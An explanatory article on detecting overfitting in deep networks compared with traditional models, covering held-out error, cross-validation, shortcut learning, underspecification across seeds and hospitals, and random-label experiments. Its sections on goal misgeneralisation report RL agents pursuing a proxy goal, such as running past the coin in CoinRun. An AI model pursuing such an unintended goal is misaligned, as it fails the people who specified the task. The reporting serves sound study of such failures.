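# Detecting overfitting in deep learning compared with traditional machine learning

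## What overfitting is and how hand-designed features helped to reveal it

A model overfits when it fits its training data in a way that raises its error on new data. The training set is the collection of examples that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Modellers keep other examples, the test set, out of training so that they can measure the model's error on new data. The generalisation gap is the model's error on new data from the same source minus its error on the training set.

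Most of the standard checks for overfitting were developed for fairly small models whose inputs a person had chosen, such as a patient's age, the temperature of a gas, or a count of edges in an image. A deep network stacks many layers of simple computing units, may have billions of parameters, and learns its own features from raw pixels or text. Some of the old checks work almost unchanged on such networks, while others lose most of their usefulness. An example small enough to work by hand makes it easier to see which checks still work.

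Suppose the true rule is y = x, and someone measures y at three places and gets (0, 0), (1, 1.3) and (2, 1.7). The measurement errors, or noise, are therefore 0, +0.3 and -0.3. The least-squares line, meaning the straight line with the smallest mean squared error on these points, is 0.15 + 0.85x. Its training error is 0.045. At two new places, x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, its mean squared distance from the true values is 0.0056. (The test error comes out below the training error only because the test values contain no noise. Noisy test measurements would add about the same amount to every model's score.)

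A quadratic can do better on the training set. The curve 1.75x - 0.45x² passes through all three points, so its training error is 0. Fitting every training example exactly, including the noise, is called interpolation. The curve's test error is 0.041, about seven times the line's. The difference is much larger further out. At x = 4, where the true value is 4, the line predicts 3.55 and the quadratic predicts -0.2. The quadratic's prediction is so low because the squared term, with its coefficient of -0.45, bends the curve downwards. The curve peaks at about x = 1.94, just before the last data point, and falls from there on.

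### Three faults that share a name

Teaching material often treats overfitting and memorising as the same thing. Google's *Overfitting*, a page in the company's machine-learning course, defines an overfit model as one that matches, or memorises, the training set so closely that it fails on new data. NIST's *How can I test whether all of the terms*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, instead defines overfitting as fitting noise, which happens when unnecessary terms let a model fit random variation "as if it were deterministic structure". Neither definition covers a model that relies on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data by using a cue that is not part of the intended function (the rule from inputs to outputs that the designers want). Fitting noise, memorising examples and relying on a shortcut often occur together, but the three-point example can produce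 each of them alone.

The least-squares line has already fitted a little noise, because the low reading at x = 2 tilted it to a slope of 0.85 instead of 1. Yet it reproduces none of the three observations, so it has memorised nothing, if memorisation means producing the correct answer for an example because that example was in the training set. However, *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both state that overfitting always involves memorisation. That is plausible for large networks that reach zero training error, but it does not hold for a model too inflexible to store any examples.

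Another rule could return the recorded value at the three training inputs and predict y = x everywhere else. Its training error is 0, its test error at 0.5 and 1.5 is also 0, and it predicts 4 at x = 4. The rule reproduces every measurement error, but the errors affect its predictions only at x = 1 and x = 2. Real networks are less tidy, but *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview essay, describes much the same pattern, called benign overfitting. The network learns the common structure and also memorises the oddities, but memorising them distorts its predictions only near those examples. Memorising can even help. A penguin is so unlike other birds that a model may do better to store it as an exception than to change its general rule for birds to fit it.

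How harmful a close fit is depends on the noise in the data. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) analyses this trade-off theoretically. Above a noise level that depends on what the modeller knows in advance, the penalty for fitting too closely grows with the square of the excess. At lower noise, an estimator can instead be penalised for fitting too loosely.

Evidence from language models also shows that a model can memorise without overfitting. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes on Wikipedia text and measured the share of next words in the training text that each model predicted correctly before its error on held-out text began to rise. This share was generally higher for larger models. The measure can overstate memorisation, however. As Wei and colleagues object, it is simply accuracy on the training set,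 and a model can finish a common phrase without having stored any particular passage.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used a stricter test on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (word pieces), reproduced the next 32 exactly. In the one-billion-parameter model, the error on these passages diverged from the error on comparison passages within the first 1% of training. Much of the memorising happened before the model's score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off. The samples are small, with 32 passages in each group, and the result conflicts with Tirumala and colleagues on whether larger models memorise faster. Still, the early timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorisation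 is a late symptom of training for too long. For image generators, *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating a large gap between training and validation error as overfitting and memorisation as a separate matter, though a model that can only return its training images shows both.

As an example of a shortcut, suppose whoever took the three measurements moved the instrument at one unit per second, so the clock reading t equals x in every row, including the test rows. The rule y = t then makes no error on the test points, although it has neither fitted noise nor stored any examples. But it fails if someone measures x = 4 at time 0, because it predicts 0.

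*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained on images of stars and moons. The stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and the moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. More data can average out noise, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually still contain patterns that allow such shortcuts.

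### The traditional checks

The simplest check for overfitting is held-out error, the error on examples that weren't used to fit the model. The line has a lower held-out error (0.0056) than the quadratic (0.041), and this comparison requires no theory. Google recommends plotting held-out error alongside training error during training. If the training error keeps falling while the held-out error starts to rise, the model is probably overfitting.

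When there is too little data to set aside a test set, modellers use cross-validation. As University of Washington lecture slides describe it, they divide the data into k parts, or folds, fit the model on all folds but one, and measure the error on the remaining fold. They repeat this for every fold and average the results. With one point per fold, the straight line in the example has an average squared error of 0.61, and its slope is 0.4, 0.85 or 1.3 depending on which point is left out. The slides suggest comparing the fitted parameters across folds, because this kind of variation is itself a warning sign. The quadratic cannot be tested this way, because infinitely many parabolas pass through the two remaining points.

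A residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. Analysts plot residuals against each input and look for leftover structure. NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part* recommends also plotting them against variables outside the model, such as the day of the measurement or the temperature of the laboratory. These plots are good at exposing a missing term but poor at exposing a superfluous one. The quadratic's residuals are all zero, so its plot shows no problem. The line's residuals are -0.15, 0.3 and -0.15, which form an arch. A line fitted to three evenly spaced points always leaves that pattern or its mirror image, unless it fits exactly, so the arch alone is not evidence that the model needs a squared term.

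To detect superfluous terms, NIST prefers to test the coefficients one by one. The analyst divides each estimate by its estimated standard deviation and doubts the term if the ratio is small. In the handbook's example, a straight-line fit of pressure against temperature, the slope is 77.5 standard deviations from zero, well above the cut-off of about 2. The tests become hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated with each other. The quadratic has no such ratio because fitting three parameters to three points leaves no scatter from which to estimate a standard deviation. But anyone who knows that y should rise with x can still object to the coefficient of -0.45 without any test points.

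The last traditional check compares the number of parameters with the number of examples. Efron (1986) fitted a two-parameter logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 100 data points and estimated that its training error rate was too low by 0.012. With only 20 of those points, the estimate rose to 0.066. According to University of Toronto (2005) lecture slides, the squared error of a fit with d free parameters is higher on fresh measurements at the same inputs than on the training data, by 2dσ²/N on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise and N is the number of examples. A single case can differ greatly from this average. In the three-point example, the mean squared noise is 0.06. Using that value for σ², the formula estimates nearly equal errors on fresh measurements, 0.125 for the line and 0.120 for the quadratic.

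### What a hand-designed feature rules out

A hand-designed feature is an input quantity that a person chose and defined. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe feature design as a way to bring human ingenuity and prior knowledge to algorithms that cannot extract the relevant information themselves, and they stress how much labour it takes.

The choice of features limits which rules a model can learn before any fitting starts. If the modeller supplies x but leaves out t, the model cannot learn the clock shortcut, however long it trains. If the modeller also leaves out x², a linear model can only fit a straight line. A pneumonia model whose only input is the measured size of a shadow on the lung cannot directly use the hospital's metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, a cue that one network working from whole images did pick up. Named features also let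 people criticise the fitted model. The coefficient of -0.45 is alarming only because x and y represent real quantities and someone has a view about how they should be related.

Hand-designed features give only partial protection, and the usual contrast with deep learning overstates it. A person can add the shortcut by hand, for example as a column of clock times. A modeller who tries hundreds of candidate columns on a small dataset will find some that match the outcome by chance. Some traditional methods also have no useful coefficients to inspect. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its whole training set and answers with the label of the closest training example. NIST warns that methods which fit the data locally are especially prone to finding structure in noise.

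Network designers still rule out some rules in advance. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut with the stars and moons. But such a design restricts a broad family of rules without providing a list of named quantities that someone can inspect one at a time.

### How a network builds features without names

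A network for images starts from pixel values. Each unit in its first layer takes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input. Units in the second layer do the same with the first layer's activations, and so on up to the output:

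h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, output = Wh + b

Here x is the raw input, each h is the list of activations in one layer, φ is the nonlinear function, and the W's and b's are parameters. The output uses the last layer's h, and the lists of activations together form the learned representation. Training adjusts all the layers together by backpropagation. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explain in *Deep Learning* that this procedure indicates how to change the parameters that compute each layer's representation from the one before. In image networks the first layer typically responds to edges, and later layers to arrangements of edges and then to parts of objects, though people supplied these descriptions after looking at what the layers responded to.

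Training does not supply them, because it scores only the final output. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the consequence:

prediction = 1.3 · max(0, x) - 0.9 · max(0, x - 1)

This network also passes through all three data points. Its predictions stay the same if its two units trade places, or if the weight going into the first unit is made ten times larger and the weight coming out ten times smaller, so that the first term reads 0.13 · max(0, 10x). A unit's position and the size of a single weight therefore have no meaning on their own, and two equally good training runs can end with different weights and unit outputs. Large networks also use what Bengio and colleagues call distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units represents an input and each unit takes part in many patterns. Experiments are needed to determine how far single units in real networks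 can still be understood.

Reading coefficients therefore loses the most value as a check for overfitting. A network has a great many weights, and the meaning of each depends on all the others, so we can't object to a single value such as -0.45. The parameter count also becomes a less reliable sign of overfitting. The two-unit network has seven parameters (four inside the units, two outgoing weights and a final constant of 0), more than twice the number of data points, yet its test error is 0.011, compared with 0.041 for the three-parameter quadratic.

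Hand-picked weights are weak evidence, but experiments with trained networks support the same conclusion. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and another 20 of the same design on the same photographs with random labels. Both groups fit their training sets almost perfectly. On unseen images, the networks trained on true labels largely agreed with one another, while those trained on random labels stayed near chance accuracy and contradicted one another with growing confidence. The two groups had the same parameter count and nearly the same training error, so neither measure could have distinguished them. Capacity theory and later work on double descent are attempts to explain why large networks trained on real labels generalise as well as they do.

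Residual plots are still partly useful in deep learning. A network that fits its training data exactly has no training residuals to plot, so the analyst has to use errors on held-out examples. Plotting those errors against the brightness of one pixel among thousands is rarely informative. Plotting them against variables the model was not given, such as the hospital, the scanner or the date, is as useful as it was with traditional models.

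Held-out error still works for deep learning because measuring it doesn't require looking inside the model. Cross-validation also works in principle, but k folds require k training runs, and for the largest networks even one run takes a lot of compute. Both methods still miss any shortcut that is also present in the test data. Someone reviewing hand-designed features might notice a column called "clock time" and question it, but finding such a shortcut in a learned representation requires separate experiments.

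Work on a deep network therefore follows roughly this order. The investigator first states the intended function and asks which other rules would fit the same data. The next steps are to compare training error with test error and check that the test set really was unseen. The investigator then measures how much a prediction depends on one training example and, for a language model, tests whether the model has stored particular text. It is worth finding out which inputs drive a prediction and examining the representation inside the network only after these checks. The last step is to repair the model and test it again.

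## Telling the intended function from others that fit the same data

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs. The intended function identifies the animal wherever it stands. But if every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based only on the ground fits those photographs equally well. Geirhos and colleagues describe real networks that make this kind of mistake, such as failing to recognise a cow on a beach or labelling an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

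An exception here is a photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The table compares the rule that classifies by the ground with one that classifies by the animal's shape and gets 3% of photographs wrong on any background.

| Test photographs | Ground rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions, as in training | 100% | 97% |
| One in twenty is an exception | 95% | 97% |
| Exceptions only | 0% | 97% |

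The shortcut (the ground rule) scores higher than the intended function (the shape rule) whenever exceptions make up less than 3% of the test photographs, because the shape rule has a 3% error rate. With one exception in twenty, the shape rule scores higher, but in a test set of 200 its lead is only four photographs (194 correct against 190), which could easily be due to chance. The ground rule gets all ten exceptions in that set wrong. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a score of 0% on the exceptions also indicates that the model is following a wrong cue rather than guessing.

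The investigator writes down the intended function, lists other rules that would fit the data about as well, and finds or builds cases on which the rules give different answers. Without the written statement, it may be unclear whether a model has made a mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Both goals fit the training mazes, so choosing the gem is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

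In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call an evaluation a stress test if it checks a stated requirement that ordinary held-out error does not measure. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for parts of the usual test set, such as the ten exceptions. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs with added blur. A contrastive test changes one thing about a single example and compares the outputs, such as by pasting the same cow onto grass and then onto sand.

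### Why training cannot choose

Training usually searches for a rule f with a low average loss on the N training examples:

L(f) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. The formula uses f only through its outputs on the training inputs, so two rules that give the same outputs there have the same loss, whatever penalty the modeller picks and however much the rules differ elsewhere. A test set with the same pattern doesn't distinguish them either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source.

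When several functions fit the same data, a learning algorithm tends to arrive at some of them rather than others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning algorithm beats another on average over all the functions that could have generated the data. Every algorithm therefore does better on some functions than on others. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. For instance, once a network has learned one simple predictor, the most common classification loss does little to make it use further evidence.

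A model with two weights is enough to show a tie being broken. Let s be +1 for a cow's shape and -1 for a camel's, let g be +1 for grass and -1 for sand, and let the label y be +1 for a cow. Grass and sand fill more of the picture than the animal does, so suppose the ground signal reaches the model three times as strong:

prediction = a·s + b·(3g)

In training s, g and y are always equal, so every pair of weights with a + 3b = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, which here moves b three times as far as a. Starting from a = b = 0, it stops at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, so the ground supplies 0.9 of the prediction and the shape 0.1. For a cow on sand the output is 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8, and the model misclassifies it as a camel. If training starts from a = 0.8 and b = 0, it stops at a = 0.82 and b = 0.06. The output for the same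 cow is then 0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64, and the model classifies it correctly. Both models have zero training error and agree on every photograph in which s and g are equal.

However, when the shortcut predicts the labels better than the intended function, as the ground rule does in the first row of the table, minimising the loss pushes the model towards the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The ink carried information from the doctors' examination that the skin in the picture might not show, so using it could improve the classifier's accuracy.

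### Listing the rivals

If a dataset has 30 named columns, a computer can quickly fit a rule to each column and to each of the 435 pairs. Someone can then read the rules that score well and decide whether each belongs to the intended function. The list is never complete, because rules can also combine three or more columns in many ways.

A radiograph shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values and about 1.26 billion pairs of values. Listing every possible rule based on them would be pointless even if it were possible, since nobody can judge a rule such as "pixel 20,413 is bright". Candidate rules have to come from knowledge of how the data were produced, including who took the pictures, with which equipment, and who labelled them. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest trying a baseline that cannot use the intended features. If a model trained on photographs with the animals removed can still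 separate "cow" from "camel", a network trained on the full pictures could also use the background, but this test does not show whether a particular network does.

Named features don't remove the problem, because one column can act as a proxy for another. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college.

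D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in linear models, a traditional statistical method. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that researchers usually group them and keep one from each group, and each model kept a different selection. The models did about equally well on held-out British data, but their scores varied far more on non-British people, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. Knowing which variant each input represented did not help in choosing between variants that nearly always occur together.

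Data can fail to determine even two parameters. In a standard epidemic model, which D'Amour and colleagues also use, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β - 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet the epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and 4.5% in the second. A traditional modeller can choose between them because D has a physical meaning and doctors can measure it in patients. The weights of an image network don't correspond to anything that can be measured outside the network.

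### Retraining with a different random seed

Nobody can list all the functions that fit a network's training data, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled some of them. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

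The spread is the evidence for underspecification because it shows that one training procedure produces networks that handle the same pictures differently. The low average might only mean that pixelated pictures are hard. The spread persisted in a larger network. Thirty copies of it, which shared one pretrained starting point and differed only in the last stage of training, had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

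The same study trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how strongly they matched a pronoun's gender to a profession, with correlations to US employment figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten retinal-image models varied more on a type of camera absent from training, but for ten skin-condition models, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

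Newer systems show the pattern too. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) retrained a speech recogniser with six seeds. Word error rates varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. With a decoder four times as large and three seeds, they varied by 0.06 and 2.66 points. A published score from one training run is therefore a poor guide to the next run of the same recipe. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that medical imaging developers who account for seed variation need a larger advantage to claim that one model beats another.

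A small spread is weaker evidence than a large one, because if the inductive bias favours a shortcut strongly enough, every seed will produce a copy that uses it. Langosco and colleagues found this consistency in their agents. Retraining can show that the training recipe allows more than one rule, but showing that a model has learned the wrong rule requires a test on which the rules give different outputs.

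### Testing at a new site

Collecting data somewhere else is often the easiest way to break an unknown link between a cue and a label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without; random guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

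The network achieved an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, both lower than its AUC on the two groups combined. It did better on the combined data because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of which were positive, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the positive images and NIH 80% of the negative ones. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image achieves an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

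That calculation shows that the hospital was a useful cue, and a second network could identify the hospital from over 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two sources. Neither fact proves that the pneumonia network used this cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and calls for experiments that manipulate the cue. Zech and colleagues ran such an experiment with groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data contained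 only 39 positive cases, but a stronger hospital cue clearly raised the internal AUC without a matching gain in Indiana.

In a table of patient records, an analyst could see a "hospital" column and delete it. Cropping one marker out of these X-rays would not have removed the cue, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source almost with certainty. Training at a single hospital would not have removed it either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one set of files had inverted colours.

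The 2026 review also describes a test of 20 large pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models' representations grouped images more by centre than by biology. However, a lower score at a new site does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that different labelling standards or harder cases can also lower a score, and that cleaner labels can raise it.

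### Separating cues that went together

When the investigator suspects a particular cue, moving only that cue is more informative. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then placed it at random. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had kept their skills but were not pursuing the coin, a failure that Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

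"Run to the end" could still mean moving right or going to the wall. To distinguish these, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. But the system's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So two parts of the same system had learned different rules, neither of which was the intended one.

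The score on such a test needs to be compared with a baseline, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava might explain the 3.63-point difference. The cows and camels case was unusually easy to interpret because the wrong rule scores exactly 0% on the exceptions.

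There seems to be no general threshold for how many exceptions training needs to discourage a shortcut. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that if situations that distinguish two goals are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses almost no average reward. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the agents kept heading for a corner until the region in which the reward could appear was quite large.

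Models also do not always learn a shortcut planted in their training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five target sounds with irrelevant background sounds during training, then tested the classifiers with and without the backgrounds. Four pairings, such as birdsong with wind, produced a shortcut, but the pairing of dogs with clocks did not. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted markers in the training questions of agents that can search the web or run code. Adding a marker suggestive of web search to factual questions later raised unnecessary searches on school mathematics problems by up to 39.2 points. Code-like markers in mathematics questions had almost no such effect on one set of factual questions and a small one on another, although the training data were equally lopsided. A correlation in the training data is therefore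 a reason to test for a shortcut, but the test may well find none.

Such tests are still needed when a model answers confidently or is larger. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that accidental associations in a language model's training text led to errors that the model made consistently and with high confidence, and that these errors persisted in larger models.

### Giving the model a new task

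Two rules can make the same predictions on every case of the original task, and an investigator can then tell them apart only by testing them on a different task. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, while Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Both accounts predict the same future positions for a single planet orbiting a heavy sun.

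Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples to output the force on a planet, and it did poorly. They also gave it force data from many solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its answers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance.

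The individual formulas deserve little weight, since a formula search applied to poor predictions will return something strange. The comparison with models given the physical variables is more informative. When Vafa and colleagues supplied the true masses, relative positions and velocities, even a nearest-neighbour method predicted the force vectors well from equally few examples. Physicists had already worked out which variables matter, and the transformer had not learned to do this from training on positions.

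*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network's design caused much of the failure. The original model cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. With two positions, which are enough to apply Newton's law over a short time step, they could read the force better than the dimensions. These readings show what information the network contained, but not whether it used that information. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so a modeller who chose between the two designs by held-out error would have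 picked the network that encoded the ellipse better than the force.

Whether that is a fault depends on the intended function. The ellipse is good enough for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves often reconstructed a board wrongly but still got its set of legal moves exactly right. A board like that is good enough for predicting legal moves, but not for a new task such as counting the pieces.

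### Whether a shortcut counts as overfitting

A statistician may object that most of this is not overfitting, since the ground rule has no generalisation gap. In the failures above, the distribution (the mix of cases the model is given) changes. Zech and colleagues stopped training when the score on held-out images ceased to improve, and they reported every result on unseen images. They describe the poor external results as distinct from overfitting in the traditional sense. Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish overfitting rules, which already fail on test data from the training source, from shortcuts, which pass there but fail elsewhere.

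The objection to the word is correct, and the distinction matters in practice. A thousand more photographs from the same pastures and deserts would not change the score of the rule based on the ground, but ten photographs of cows on a beach would show that the rule fails when the background changes.

But what counts as the same source depends on where people intend to use the model. Someone who wants to detect pneumonia in any hospital has a sample of only two hospitals, however many thousand X-rays each one supplied. Indiana is then a new draw from the same population of hospitals, and the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is an ordinary generalisation gap, though a single new site gives only a rough estimate of it. The same reasoning applies to a logistic regression on patient records from two hospitals. In both cases, the modeller can hold out whole hospitals instead of randomly chosen patients.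 Comparing training and test error may then detect the fault, but only if the cue works differently at the held-out hospitals. The ground rule, for example, would still score perfectly on a new farm where all the cows stand on grass.

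## Comparing training error with test error

In traditional machine learning, a modeller compares the training error with the test error. If both are high, the model is underfitting, meaning it is too simple to capture the pattern. If the training error is low and the test error is much higher, as with the quadratic in the three-point example, the model has probably overfitted.

The gap between the two errors is hard to interpret on its own. In the NIH collection of chest X-rays, 1.2% of images show pneumonia, so a model that always predicts "no pneumonia" is wrong about 1.2% of the time on both training and new patients. It has no generalisation gap, even though it never detects the disease. A large gap can also be harmless. Suppose a random tenth of the labels are wrong in both the training and test sets. A network that fits every training label has a training error of 0, but it will disagree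 with a tenth of the test labels even if it classifies every new case correctly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the gap of a model that interpolates noisy data can never fall below the noise level, however much data it has. In this example, the smallest possible gap for such a model is therefore ten percentage points.

### Why large models looked suspect

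Before deep learning, a modeller who saw zero training error in a model with many parameters would usually expect high test error, because a long enough search will find a rule that fits by luck. Suppose ten yes-or-no labels are assigned by coin flips. A rule chosen in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. Someone who tries 1,000 unrelated rules has a 62% chance of finding at least one that does, and that rule will be wrong on half of new cases. With 20 labels, the chance of finding a match drops to about 0.1%. The risk of a lucky fit therefore depends on how many different rules the model can represent compared with the number of examples.

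Capacity theory extends this reasoning to classes with infinitely many rules. Its main concept is uniform convergence. Let L(h) be the true error of a model h and L̂(h) its training error. A class of models has uniform convergence if, for any small ε and δ, a large enough training set gives

P( |L(h) - L̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in the class ) ≥ 1 - δ

whatever the source of the data. Because the inequality covers every model in the class at once, it covers whichever one the training procedure picks. A bad model would then reveal itself through a high training error.

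For two-way classification, a class has this property exactly when its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways. In the worst case, the gap between training and true error is roughly √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples.

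Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) review what this implies for neural networks in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*. When the units compute functions such as max(0, z), the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, √(d/n) would be 5.7 even if d were only as large as the number of parameters. A bound that large is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is loose for small models too. For Efron's two-parameter logistic regression on 100 points, √(2/100) is 0.14, while Efron estimated the actual shortfall in the training error at 0.012. The guarantee is loose because it has to hold for every possible data source, including the worst case, and the shortfall is usually smaller on real data.

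The theory gives a guarantee when a model's capacity is low and no guarantee when it is high, so it never implied that a high-capacity model must fail. Capacity is also not the same as the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can pass above or below any number of suitably placed points. For linear models on named features, though, the two quantities are nearly equal, so counting coefficients was a sensible habit. Textbooks turned it into a rule. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a standard textbook as warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

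### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained several standard networks on the true labels, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture, size and training settings. The table shows error rates without data augmentation or weight decay, two common methods for reducing overfitting. Random guessing gives a test error of 90%.

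| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |

The networks fitted labels unrelated to the images, and this took only a little longer than fitting the true labels. They also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each, which makes these results less surprising. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about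 103,000 parameters, and the Inception network has 16 times as many.

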